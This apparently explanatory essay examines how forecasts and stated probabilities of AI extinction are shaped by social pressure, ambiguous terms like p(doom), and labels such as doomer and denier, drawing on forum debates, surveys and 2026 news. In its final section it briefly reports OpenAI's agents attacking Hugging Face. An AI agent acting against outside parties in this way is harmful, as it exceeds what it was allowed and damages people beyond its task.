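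Habryka defended the date on principle, arguing that people who believe AGI is close should say so loudly because it lets others prove them wrong and gives the public a chance to act in time. This is a good argument for publishing a forecast, but it less clearly supports putting a single year in the title, which can misstate what the forecaster believes. A co-author stressed that the team never confidently predicted AGI in 2027 and had said on its website that the scenario was plausible and roughly the most likely timeline.

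The year in which a forecaster thinks AGI is most likely to arrive can still have a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 85% chance that AGI doesn't arrive then and a 51% chance that it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030. If the forecast is titled after its most likely year, a reader who knows only the title would think it much more confident than it is.

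Others defended the title. One commenter doubted that any alternative would have attracted as much attention, and another pointed out that only about seven paragraphs of the scenario describe superintelligence. A third, who thought the forecast dates were too early, said nobody would fault the title if AI clearly no longer looked like a normal technology by the end of 2027.

By that standard, it is too early to grade the scenario. Kokotajlo's group has kept publishing forecasts since then, and its August 2026 update slightly shortened its timelines. A group that only wanted to protect its credibility would have a reason to move its dates later as 2027 approached, though one that wanted attention would have a reason not to.

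### Preparing for early dates

Someone can work as if AGI will arrive soon without thinking that it probably will. In a comment on Taylor's essay, an employee of Yudkowsky's institute, writing in a personal capacity, suggested that this could make people's timelines look distorted when they were responding sensibly to uncertainty. Another commenter cited a paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt that gives the usual argument for working this way. If AGI comes early, people will have done less safety work by then, so each additional piece is worth more. It is also easier to tell what will be useful in the near future.

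Suppose 100 people work on safety each year, and AGI will arrive in either 5 or 25 years. Suppose also that extra work becomes less valuable in proportion to the total, so that doubling the total halves the value of one more year of a person's work. If each piece of work helps in only one of the two scenarios, the comparison looks like this:

| | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
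| Total work before AGI, in person-years | 500 | 2,500 |
| Relative value of one more person-year, if this scenario happens | 5 | 1 |
| Value multiplied by probability | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The next person-year is better spent on the early scenario, even though the late one is four times as likely. In this example, that holds whenever the early scenario's probability is above one in six.

How urgent a project is depends partly on how long the work takes. One commenter explained that bread due in an hour can be more urgent than coffee due in fifteen minutes, because the oven has to heat up and the coffee needs only ten minutes. Benson-Tilsen's work on enhancing human intelligence can help only if AGI comes late and people start soon. Funders who turn it down because AGI might come early leave the late scenario, which is the more likely one in the example, without a project that would not be ready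 in time if started later.

Taylor answered that people should estimate each outcome's probability before they consider how much it matters. Otherwise, their plans start to affect their forecasts. The confusion is worse for listeners, who can see what others are working on but not the probabilities behind it. A newcomer who meets ten researchers preparing for AGI in five years may conclude that all ten expect it by then and adopt that forecast, even though none of them made it.

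People can make this mistake about governments too. According to one commenter, the United States justified the Space Shuttle with claims of savings that obviously didn't add up. The Soviet Union assumed the Americans had a secret use for it and built a copy to be ready.

Planning for early dates could also reconcile the two accounts of Open Philanthropy. According to the insider who answered Yudkowsky, many staff thought their money could do the most good in early and dangerous scenarios. The foundation could therefore publish a median of 2050 and still spend most of its safety money preparing for advanced AI to arrive much sooner. Outsiders could have inferred too early a date from its grants or wrongly predicted its grants from Cotra's report.

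## Pressure on the probability of extinction that people state

Someone who gives a probability of extinction in public may privately believe a different one. Some people who fear AI think their allies understate the danger to sound respectable, while some skeptics think effective altruists overstate it to fit in. Both accusations came up in one exchange on the EA Forum.

### "Polite company"

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy started the exchange with a short post about how people describe the danger. Yudkowsky's message is that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Many effective altruists say instead that it is hard to predict whether superintelligence will kill everyone, but the chance is worryingly high and the world isn't prepared. As Muehlhauser understood him, Yudkowsky thinks they choose this wording largely because of what they can say "in polite company".

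Muehlhauser thought the difference had less to do with social pressure than with how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technologies. Since 2010, his independent impression has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone will probably die or be severely disempowered. He is less sure once he accounts for comparable cases and other people's opinions. Both answers are honest, but someone who heard one in private and the other in public could wrongly conclude that he was hiding something.

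titotal replied that the pressure works in the opposite direction. In his view, effective altruists face "massive social pressure" to take the arguments for doom seriously, and people who secretly suspect that it's all nonsense diplomatically say something like the cautious sentence above. So Yudkowsky thinks the sentence hides greater fear, titotal thinks it hides disbelief, and Muehlhauser says it can be sincere. A listener who hears only the sentence can't tell which of them is right about the speaker.

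Another commenter said both accusations could be true, because skeptics might tone down their views within effective altruism while believers tone theirs down outside it. A more general explanation from the discussion was that if most people in a group want a minimum wage of $15 an hour, members who want $0 and members who want $40 will both feel pressed to moderate their views. People at both ends will therefore complain even if the group treats them no worse than any other group would.

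One participant who leaned toward skepticism said that nobody had unfairly maligned or censored him much, though people had mostly ignored his arguments. Linch, another forum user, doubted that this experience was strong evidence, because the participant's estimates of existential risk were close to the community's median. Linch contrasted him with titotal and Vasco Grilo, whose estimates were closer to a person's lifetime risk of dying from lightning than to the risk of dying from heart disease. Grilo confirmed that he put the chance of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in a million.

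The participant answered that he differed from the community in other ways. He would accept some more risk for faster progress, and he was largely comfortable with humans losing control to AI. These are serious disagreements, but they aren't evidence of how people react to someone who gives a tiny probability.

Others have complained that the community ignores its critics. David Mathers, another forum user, found it disturbing that leading organisations seemed to have ignored the work of David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises the calculations behind the case for reducing existential risk. Mathers considered the work serious, although he thought Thorstad sometimes pushed his points too far. Being ignored gives skeptics a reason to leave the community, though little reason to state a probability they don't believe.

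### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of the expected social consequences. He set out the theory in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). People weigh the satisfaction of speaking honestly against the reaction they expect, and some decide that honesty isn't worth it. This differs from an information cascade, in which people sincerely adopt the view they copy. Someone falsifying a preference still knows what they think and might tell a friend.

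Kuran's reasoning about preferences also applies to probabilities. Suppose three people privately put the risk of extinction at 2%, 18% and 70%, and each states a number halfway between their own and the one they think the audience expects.

| What the audience expects | Skeptic (2%) says | Moderate (18%) says | Pessimist (70%) says | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expectation, so everyone is honest | 2% | 18% | 70% | 30% |
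| 50%, as on a worried forum | 26% | 34% | 60% | 40% |
| 2%, as among dismissive outsiders | 2% | 10% | 36% | 16% |
| 30%, the group's true average | 16% | 24% | 50% | 30% |

The worried forum produces the inflation that titotal describes, and the dismissive outsiders produce the understatement that Yudkowsky suspects. When the audience expects the group's true average, the average of the stated numbers is still correct, but the gap between the skeptic and the pessimist shrinks from 68 points to 34. The group then seems to agree far more than it does, and a survey that reports only the average would not show this distortion.

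The pressure depends only on the punishment people expect, even if nobody would impose it. *Democratising Risk*, an EA Forum post by two researchers, describes the reception of their paper criticising the study of existential risk. Many effective altruist readers improved the paper's arguments. Others accused the researchers of bad intentions, and some tried to prevent publication, largely out of fear of the consequences. In the discussion of the paper, one commenter wrote that anyone who had said funders would be upset did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and the head of EA Funds, another grantmaker, expressed interest in funding critiques. If they meant it, some people were trying to avoid a punishment these funders did not plan. The paper was about methods, though, not anyone's estimate of AI risk.

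Kuran also explained why opinion can seem to change overnight. In his account of the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, many citizens had hidden their opposition to communist rule, and each was waiting for enough others to speak first. Once a few people protested, it became safer for the next few to join them. A similar process might explain why several current and former employees of AI companies made news with high estimates after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. But this would require that they had been hiding those estimates, which nobody has shown.

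### Which way the testimony points

Some testimony supports titotal's claim. An anonymous LessWrong commenter wrote that people get further on the site by promoting concern about AI than by dismissing it. Wil Perkins, an EA Forum user who thinks doom messaging is fearmongering, introduced his criticism as going "against the grain". Both felt that the majority disapproved but spoke anyway. People who kept quiet matter most to titotal's claim, but their testimony is the hardest to get.

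The pressure can also apply to the method behind an estimate. In a discussion of a post by Nuño Sempere, a commenter felt uneasy about pressure from friends to accept Soares's criticism of Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith had split the case for catastrophe into steps and multiplied their probabilities, so that six steps at 60% each, for example, would give about 5%. Soares considers this method biased because disaster could come about in many ways. The commenter wanted to treat Soares's objection as one consideration among several, but friends treated the matter as settled. Someone replied that the friends might be confusing four claims, including that they personally found Soares's arguments convincing and that his arguments had disproved the idea that catastrophe depends on a whole chain of steps. Anyone who gives up the method under this pressure will probably raise their estimate too, and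 may never notice that the pressure influenced them.

Open dissent can nonetheless be popular. In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, his running page on the EA Forum, Matthew Barnett explained why he is more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less inclined to support heavy regulation. The entry had 134 points in a later copy of the page. Barnett was already well known on the forum, so a newcomer might be received less warmly.

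Other testimony suggests that people understate their fears. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urges people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", especially if they work in AI policy. It argues that listeners pick up on social cues, so they will treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if speakers do, and are more likely to take the threat seriously if speakers act as if it is obvious and serious. If this is right, people who understate their fears help create the disapproval they are trying to avoid.

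In a related complaint, someone replying to Muehlhauser guessed, without much confidence, that behind-the-scenes policy work had done more harm than good, partly because people often couldn't discuss their real motives. In this account, those people ended up mixing existential risk with politically charged short-term issues, and their efforts backfired when the political mood changed.

In his Astral Codex Ten *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Scott Alexander writes that the moderates and MIRI both honestly believe their positions and that, by coincidence, each also thinks its own message is better public relations. The moderates want to keep good relations with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language and might respond to a clear warning. Selection could explain the coincidence without anyone misstating what they believe, since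 people with moderate views probably find it easier to work with officials and are more likely to take jobs that require it.

A worried questioner can also lead people to state a lower probability. *Varieties of Doom* describes a hypothetical exchange in 1900 in which someone puts the probability of doom from the greenhouse effect at 20% but opposes a ban on the machines that cause it. The questioner then tells the audience that this person is a maniac playing Russian roulette with everyone on earth. Someone who wants AI development to continue and expects this reaction has a reason to say 1% instead.

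The same uncertainty affects surveys of AI researchers. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an EA Forum post about a protest group, describes a colleague's argument that researchers understate the danger because they don't want to believe their profession could end the world. The writer replied that researchers might overstate it, because their field has been promoting the idea since 1956 that powerful AI is imminent. The writer dismissed both explanations as "vague opinions about cultural bias" and preferred to examine people's reasoning.

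Hinton's statements show how hard it is to tell whether someone has adjusted a number. *The Problem*, which argues that AI is extremely dangerous, quotes him as saying that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. He put the risk "of the existential threat" above 50% in a question-and-answer session in April 2024. He may have chosen a lower number for governments because he thought they would listen to it. But an existential threat can include more than extinction, and the higher figure has no time limit. He may also have allowed for other people's opinions in only one of the answers.

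### One word for many events

People can adjust a number to their audience without lying if they can choose what it refers to. This is especially easy with *p(doom)*, because speakers rarely say which outcome they mean. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 15% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years and a 60% chance that someone does so this century. She also thinks that, whenever it is built, there is a 40% chance that humans lose control soon afterward, and that if they do, there is a 50% chance that everyone dies soon after that.

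| What she means by "doom" | Her p(doom) |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies within about ten years | 3% |
| Everyone dies this century | 12% |
| Everyone dies, if someone builds superintelligence | 20% |
| Humans lose control this century | 24% |
| Humans lose control, if someone builds superintelligence | 40% |

A person could truthfully tell skeptical relatives that the probability of extinction is 3% and tell colleagues in AI safety that it is 40%. A study that compared the two answers would show a large effect of the audience, even though the person's beliefs hadn't changed.

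*Stop talking about p(doom)*, a LessWrong post online by April 2024, asks people worried about existential risk to drop the term. The post points out that the term has several meanings, each of which raises different questions. A person might give a low number because they doubt that language models can lead to AGI, doubt that AGI would quickly become superintelligent, or expect alignment to be easy. People who don't say which event they mean can end up arguing about the wrong question. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses the term for the chance that AI ever kills humanity, however far in the future.

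One comment under the post gives the example of two people, Alice and Bob. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, by which she means that humans will very likely lose control of their future, though she isn't especially worried that AI will kill everyone. Bob expects much the same future, but he takes "doom" to mean that everyone dies, so he says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob thinks humans will probably stay in charge, when he puts the chance of losing control at 95% and considers that acceptable. They disagree about whether losing control would be acceptable, but because they define "doom" differently, they seem to disagree about what will happen.

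The post's author also thinks p(doom) has become a shibboleth, a marker of group membership. People worried about AI celebrate when someone powerful uses the term, and some give a high number to show they belong or to start a conversation. In the author's view, this makes it harder to discuss the real probability and lets opponents lump everyone together as "doomers" and dismiss them all when one makes a bad argument. The evidence for this is thin. The author calls the post complete speculation based partly on arguments on Twitter, and supports the point about signalling with a half-remembered joke that people whose p(doom) is too low can't join the effective altruists' "cuddle pile".

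Another reason to drop the term is that explicit probabilities sound strange to most people, and listeners who hear one attached to a claim that also sounds strange may reject both. The author notes that campaigners persuaded the public to worry about climate change, nuclear war and asteroids without focusing on such numbers. For a general audience, the author recommends plain statements such as "It's risky." With people who understand probability, the author would name the exact event.

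One commenter replied that telling people AI is risky invites the answer that all technologies are risky and everyone is still alive. The commenter couldn't see how to respond to that without mentioning probabilities. The commenter also thought that believing AI might kill everyone is a far stronger shibboleth than any term for it, so new vocabulary would change little. The post's author answered that people react more to familiar phrases than to ideas. For example, some people avoid the label "effective altruist" but still try to give to effective charities.

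The advice to name the event is sound whichever of them is right about signalling. The advice to avoid numbers in public has a drawback that the commenters didn't discuss. Vague wording such as "a worryingly high chance" can mean 5% or 90%, so Yudkowsky and titotal can each suspect that it hides the opposite belief. Asking for a number at least makes people commit to something others can compare with what they say elsewhere.

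Another commenter complained that p(doom) estimates are so rough that any figure means anything from 0% to 100%. Someone answered that a tenfold error in either direction around 10% covers about 1% to 50%. This follows if the error applies to the odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, which become 1 to 90 (about 1%) when divided by ten and 10 to 9 (about 53%) when multiplied by ten. That range is too wide to settle most arguments, but it excludes both Grilo's one in a million and the near-certainty of the most pessimistic forecasters.

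Listeners can misinterpret even a precise statement. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post wondered whether people hear "AI will kill us all" as complete confidence or as exaggeration. Some might hear "There's a high risk" as near-certainty, and others as a polite way of saying that extinction almost certainly won't happen. Speakers who expect listeners to discount a warning have a reason to make it stronger, and listeners who expect that exaggeration have a reason to discount it more.

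### Raising the number to justify regulation

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, wrote on the EA Forum that she suspects many people in AI safety put the risk above 90% partly because they need such a high number to justify regulation. She argued that many of them are libertarians who see technological progress as good, so they have to believe AI is uniquely dangerous to support restricting it without giving up that view. She considers a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe more than enough to justify a pause, so she feels no need for a higher figure.

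One commenter, who had been involved with AI safety for several years outside the San Francisco Bay Area, didn't recognise this description. In their experience, people commonly say that a 1%, 5% or 10% chance is enough to take the danger very seriously. The commenter searched for a few minutes and found nobody arguing on libertarian grounds that a 10% to 25% risk wasn't worth addressing, but admitted that such an argument would be hard to search for. The commenter also cited an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz as evidence that a leading LessWrong writer rejects the idea that technology is always good. Elmore replied that the essay supported her, because she remembered it as mostly sympathetic to that idea and treating AGI as an exception. The commenter answered that Mowshowitz calls the argument "obvious nonsense" at the end of the essay, and Elmore took the commenter's word for it.

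Another participant partly supported her and recalled writing a post because many people were arguing for a far stronger claim than they needed. This shows that people overstate what is needed to justify regulation, but they may do so because they sincerely believe the stronger claim.

Elmore's accusation is hard to confirm by looking only at people who want a pause. Someone who would restrict AI only if the risk were above 90% will support a pause only if they put the risk that high. Supporters with strict libertarian standards would therefore tend to give high estimates even if nobody had inflated theirs. Researchers could test the accusation better by first asking a large group whether they favour regulation. They would then tell a random half that a proposed law applies only if the risk is at least 50%, and the other half that 5% is enough, before asking everyone to estimate the risk.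 If supporters of regulation gave higher estimates when the threshold was 50%, that would be evidence that they adjust their estimates to fit the policy.

People may also defend an estimate because they have already published it. Violet Hour, an EA Forum user, observed that people who predict disaster often say they would be relieved to be wrong. They would probably welcome a discovery that prevented the disaster, since their forecast would still look reasonable. They may be less willing to welcome proof that the forecast had been unreasonable from the start, which would be better news for humanity than continued danger but worse for their reputation. The same pressure applies to skeptics who have publicly called the danger absurd.

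### Measuring the pressure

Nobody seems to have published a study that isolates the effect of social pressure on estimates of AI extinction risk. AI Impacts randomly varied the wording of its survey question, which is different from varying who will see the answer. Comparing anonymous surveys with famous people's public statements wouldn't isolate the effect either, because the two groups are made up of different people and often answer different questions.

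In the simplest experiment, researchers would ask several hundred forum users for the probability that AI kills everyone by 2100. A random half would answer anonymously, and the rest would know that the forum will publish their answers under their names. If titotal is right, the named answers on the EA Forum should be higher. If the pressure is toward the middle, the two averages could match, but the anonymous answers should be more spread out. To test Yudkowsky's suspicion, the researchers would need to survey people who work in policy, and the named group would have to believe that government officials will read their answers. If he is right, the named answers should be lower.

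People may also think harder, or joke less, when their names are attached, so the experiment should include a question with no social meaning for the group, such as the chance of a large earthquake in a given region. Suppose the average AI estimate is 20% with names and 12% without, and the average earthquake estimate is 12% with names and 10% without. Attaching names raises the AI estimate by 8 points and the earthquake estimate by 2, so pressure specific to AI could explain about 6 points.

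Members of a small community may not trust a promise of anonymity. Survey researchers can address this with a technique called the list experiment. Half of the participants see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I think the risk of extinction from AI is negligible." If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of the group agrees with the sensitive statement, though nobody has revealed whether they do. The method needs many participants. If individual counts typically differ from the average by about one, the margin of error would be roughly 20 percentage points with 200 people in each half, and still about 9 points with 1,000 in each half.

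Researchers could also ask the same people to answer for two audiences, several months apart and in random order. The question would have to name the same event and date both times, unlike the two questions Hinton answered. It would also have to ask separately for the person's independent impression and their considered view. Otherwise, someone like Muehlhauser could honestly give two different answers and appear to be hiding one of them.

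The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys a standing panel, so it can follow forecasters over time. A similar panel of AI company employees could record their confidential and public estimates before and after they leave their jobs. If pressure from an employer had lowered someone's public estimate, that estimate should rise when they leave, while the confidential one stays roughly the same. If both rise, the person has probably changed their mind, and may have left for that reason.

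None of these methods would detect pressure that has changed what someone sincerely believes. Elmore estimated the probability of the worst outcomes at 20% to 40% in 2023, and later at about 60%. She attributed the increase partly to advances in AI and political events, but mainly to feeling scared and powerless every day. She would have given the same 60% in an anonymous survey as she published under her name.

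## Labels: doomer, denier, skeptic and their rivals

People who disagree about AI extinction risk also disagree about what to call one another. Someone who fears disaster may be called a doomer, a pessimist or a decel, and someone who doesn't may be called a skeptic, a realist, an accelerationist or a denier. Some of these labels describe a person's forecast, others describe the policy they favor, and a few mainly express contempt.

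### What a label does to an argument

A label can make people with different views look like one group. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Jacob Coxon's resignation with earlier ones and calls Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 "nearly identical". Coxon warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg quotes Leike's complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million could make the same complaint.

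A label can also suggest where a belief came from. Some critics of AI safety use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they see as overlapping movements behind both the pursuit of AGI and the fear of it. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), some of these critics trace every concern about alignment to eugenics. Defenders answer that the acronym treats separate ideas as one, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who first worried about it believed.

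Once people share a label, one person's mistake can count against all of them. Suppose one so-called doomer gives a 90% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2030, and another gives 1%. The first has then given a 10% chance that this doesn't happen, and the second 99%. If 2030 passes uneventfully, that result favours the second person's view over the first's by a factor of about 10. A commentator who writes that "the doomers were wrong again" blames both for a forecast that only one of them made. The failed forecast is a reason to doubt the second person's estimate only if that estimate relied on the same faulty reasoning.

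### Doomer

Ruby, a forum user who wrote a post against the word "doomer", had assumed it meant someone with a p(doom) above roughly 80%. A few people at a party had different definitions, ranging from someone who thinks doom is plausible enough to act on, to someone who thinks it is nearly certain.

How many people count as doomers depends heavily on the definition. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey released in September 2026 was 10%, so at least half of the researchers who replied are doomers if the threshold is 10%, but at most a quarter are, and probably far fewer, if it is 80%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Musk and Amodei both run companies that develop AI, so a reader who sees all three called doomers learns little about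 what any of them wants to do.

Ruby's main worry was that the word turns a belief someone holds because of the evidence they have into part of their identity. The idea came from the essayist Paul Graham, who argued that people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity. People also tend to share the views of those around them, so a name makes it easy to treat a group of friends as a rival tribe.

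The word's tone also bothered Ruby. "Doomer" resembles "boomer", as in the dismissive "OK boomer", and it seemed to Ruby that outsiders used the word more than the people it described. Ruby thought there might be an innocent reason for this, since people rarely need a name for what they have in common with like-minded friends.

Ruby preferred descriptions such as "people who assign 80% or more to doom", and thought their length was an advantage because it discourages people from talking about one another instead of evidence. As shorter alternatives, Ruby suggested "AI pessimist" for a person who thinks a bad outcome quite likely, and "AI concerned" for one who thinks it likely enough to worry about.

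One reply is that groups often adopt a hostile name and use it until it stops being an insult. Ruby gave the example of rationalists, whom people call "Rats" without much malice. A commenter in a separate LessWrong discussion wrote that people who expect AI to go wrong by default already accept "doomer". Ruby thought even an inoffensive name would do damage, because it would tie people to a forecast they should revise as the evidence changes.

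"AI pessimist" is ambiguous too. In another discussion, a participant who thought a treaty against superintelligence was achievable noted that this could make them an "AI optimist". Welcoming human extinction, as a few people do, could also make someone an optimist. Someone answered that optimists think AI will be helpful, pessimists think it will be harmful, and "It's not that deep." Those definitions are good enough for casual conversation but work less well in an argument about extinction, because someone who expects AI to cause mass unemployment counts as a pessimist even if they think the risk of extinction is negligible.

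Ruby's case rests on experience and argument, but an experiment could test it. Researchers would show several thousand readers the same short argument for AI extinction risk and randomly describe its writer as "an AI doomer", "an AI pessimist" or "a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 15%". Readers would rate the argument, and those not told the writer's probability would guess it. If the word "doomer" makes people dismissive, readers who see it should rate the argument lower. Half of each group could first read about a failed prediction by someone else described the same way, which would show whether readers hold one person's error against another.

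### Denier and the comparison with climate change

Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) collects insults that critics have aimed at people who worry about AI, including "paranoid", "fearmongers" and "AI weenies". It also proposes names for the critics. "AI risk skeptics" doubt that superintelligence is likely to be dangerous, that the harm would be severe or that safety research is worth paying for. "AI risk deniers", a more extreme group, reject any concern about AI, even about systems already in use. Yampolskiy first used the term "AI risk denier" in 2015.

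Yampolskiy adapted his formal definition of a denier from the language used for climate change denial. It covers anyone who rejects the scientific consensus on AI risk or doubts it without good reason. He thinks many deniers call themselves skeptics, and that people can also deny a risk implicitly by accepting the science but failing to act on it. But he considers "skepticism" a reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet. By that rule, people who doubt only that a future AI will cause extinction are skeptics. He doesn't apply the rule consistently, since he introduces his list of arguments for skepticism with a remark about the "denialists' mindset".

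The stronger label, "denier", fits Gary Marcus badly. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that he considers cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans. He isn't a denier under Yampolskiy's definition, because he worries about systems that already exist.

The definition also requires a scientific consensus. The consensus in climate science rests on a vast number of measurements, which someone who denies that the planet is warming has to explain away. Yampolskiy's evidence for a consensus on AI risk consists of open letters with thousands of signatures, industry coalitions and new research centres. These show that many experts want developers to put resources into safety, but not how likely extinction is.

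Surveys of AI researchers don't show a consensus either. In the latest AI Impacts survey, a researcher who put the risk at 1% was below the median, but many others gave similar estimates. The closest respondents came to agreement was that the risk exceeds 1%, which three-quarters accepted, but the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

Yampolskiy would discount many of these researchers as the wrong experts. He argues that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an authority on its safety, just as an expert on cement doesn't necessarily know where to put the emergency exits. He has a point, but if only safety researchers count, the consensus comes largely from people who chose the field because they were already worried. Climate science may also attract worried people, but an outsider can check a temperature record without sharing their concerns.

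The climate comparison also came up on LessWrong, when users looked for a counterpart to "doomer" that was equally short and respectful. Their suggestions included "foomers", "Vroomers", "Sunnysiders" and "AI maniacs". Someone proposed "deniers" but wondered whether it was too harsh. One participant objected that the word implies far more evidence than exists, estimating that there are trillions of data points or more for climate change and perhaps 100 for AI risk.

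The objection makes sense if each data point is weak. Suppose a skeptic starts at 0.1%, and each independent observation is 2% more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A hundred observations multiply the odds by 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7, which brings the skeptic to only 0.7%. A thousand multiply the odds by about 400 million, which makes the skeptic almost certain. A hundred stronger observations could also be convincing, so the strength of the observations matters as well as their number.

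An opponent replied that the people dismissing the risk were the ones claiming certainty. The claim at issue was only that AGI poses an existential risk, and the opponent thought it irrational or uninformed to reject the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The objector agreed with the statement but still thought the climate analogy misleading, and these two views are compatible. A 5% risk may well deserve priority, but someone who estimates it at 0.5% isn't rejecting a measurement, as a climate denier would be.

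Another commenter doubted that the targets would accept the name. Climate deniers dispute whether the climate is changing, while many AI optimists agree that AI will transform the world but disagree about whether that will be good. The commenter compared them to imaginary climate deniers who say "yes, and that is great news and we need more of it". Someone pointed out that a few opponents of climate policy do say this, because carbon dioxide helps plants grow, but agreed that it would be odd to call them deniers.

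Yampolskiy also uses a distinction from Seth Baum's 2018 work on skepticism about superintelligence as a political tool. Intellectual skepticism aims at understanding, while politicized skepticism has some other purpose. His examples are tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe and oil companies that dismissed climate concerns they knew were valid. He argues that AI companies have a similar interest in avoiding regulation.

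Baum's distinction is about motives, so it can't separate good arguments from bad ones. If a lobbyist and an independent academic both argued that superintelligence is a century away, only the lobbyist's skepticism would be politicized, but the same rebuttal would answer both. The distinction is more useful for deciding how much to trust someone's claims when nobody can check them, such as a company's account of its own safety tests. Worry can also be politicized, for example when a company exaggerates the danger to get rules that burden its competitors.

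### More than two sides

Two people can both reject the argument for extinction and agree about little else. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a LessWrong post from 2023, therefore divides the debate into three sides. Doomers, such as Yudkowsky, worry that AI will end the world. Boosters, such as the investor Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, worry that panic and regulation will prevent AI from improving it. Realists, such as Marcus and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, worry about what powerful people will do with AI. On each major question, two sides tend to line up against the third:

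| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Are enthusiasts playing down serious risks? | Doomers, realists | Boosters |
| Should extinction be a major concern now? | Doomers | Realists, boosters |
| Could something like AGI arrive within a few years? | Doomers, boosters | Realists |

The post's main example is the Munk Debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against LeCun and Mitchell. LeCun treated the dangers as technical problems that engineers could solve. Mitchell questioned whether AI could become an existential threat in the near term and pointed to job losses and disinformation. The post's author found both LeCun and Mitchell convincing but had trouble reconciling their arguments until he or she separated boosters from realists.

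Commenters found people who don't fit the scheme. Bengio worries about both extinction and the power AI gives to companies. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly taken existential risk seriously while building the technology. LeCun doesn't fit neatly among the boosters because he expects superintelligence to emerge gradually. One commenter proposed a grid with the speed of progress on one axis and the level of danger on the other. Observers tend to overlook people who think AI is advancing slowly and isn't very dangerous, because they have little reason to join the debate.

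A separate objection to "realist" was that it implies the people it describes are right. A commenter suggested "mundane-ist" for those who think the dangers of AI resemble those of any other technology, but admitted that it isn't a real word. The author had wanted a single inoffensive word and called "realist" one of the least bad options. The author also agreed that positions should be separated from people, having heard Mitchell say in an interview that existential risk was possible but a lower priority than other problems.

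"Accelerationist" and "decel" describe people by the policy they favour. An accelerationist wants faster AI development, and "decel", short for decelerationist, is a mostly hostile name for someone who wants to slow it down. A person's forecast doesn't determine which policy they favour. One commenter under the three-sided post, who worked on climate change, felt "a little bit doomer and a little bit accelerationist". The commenter thought AI might end the world, but put the risk of climate change ending civilisation at around 20% and feared that humans couldn't solve climate change alone.

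Even polite terms can favour one side. Bristow and colleagues point out that "near-term" can make people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, while "long-term" can flatter people who work on extinction. Using "safety" only for extinction also implies that a biased policing system doesn't threaten the safety of the people it harms. The paper describes two stereotyped camps, Ethics and Alignment, whose quarrel became more prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Researchers concerned with existing harms objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative ones.

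The two camps have much in common, including support for regulation and doubts about how seriously companies take their responsibilities. *Views on AI aren't binary* warns that sorting everyone into two camps makes stereotypes easier to believe and leaves fewer "surprising validators", people whose support for a claim is persuasive because it is unexpected. If a well-known critic of talk about extinction began to take the risk seriously, loyalty to the worried camp couldn't explain the change, so an outsider would learn more from the critic's opinion than from another warning by Yudkowsky.

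### Hoaxes and doomers in 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, in July 2026 and Coxon resigned in September, the argument over labels moved into party politics. President Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. The Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026) quotes him comparing the claim to the "Global Warming Scam" and blaming the radical left for both. Trump used the comparison to suggest that the warnings were another false alarm, whereas Yampolskiy had used climate change to suggest that skeptics were ignoring science.

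Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported a claim by David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was running a billion-dollar plot to turn the public against AI. The label attributes people's fear to a campaign without considering whether they have good reason to be afraid. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the new warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season.

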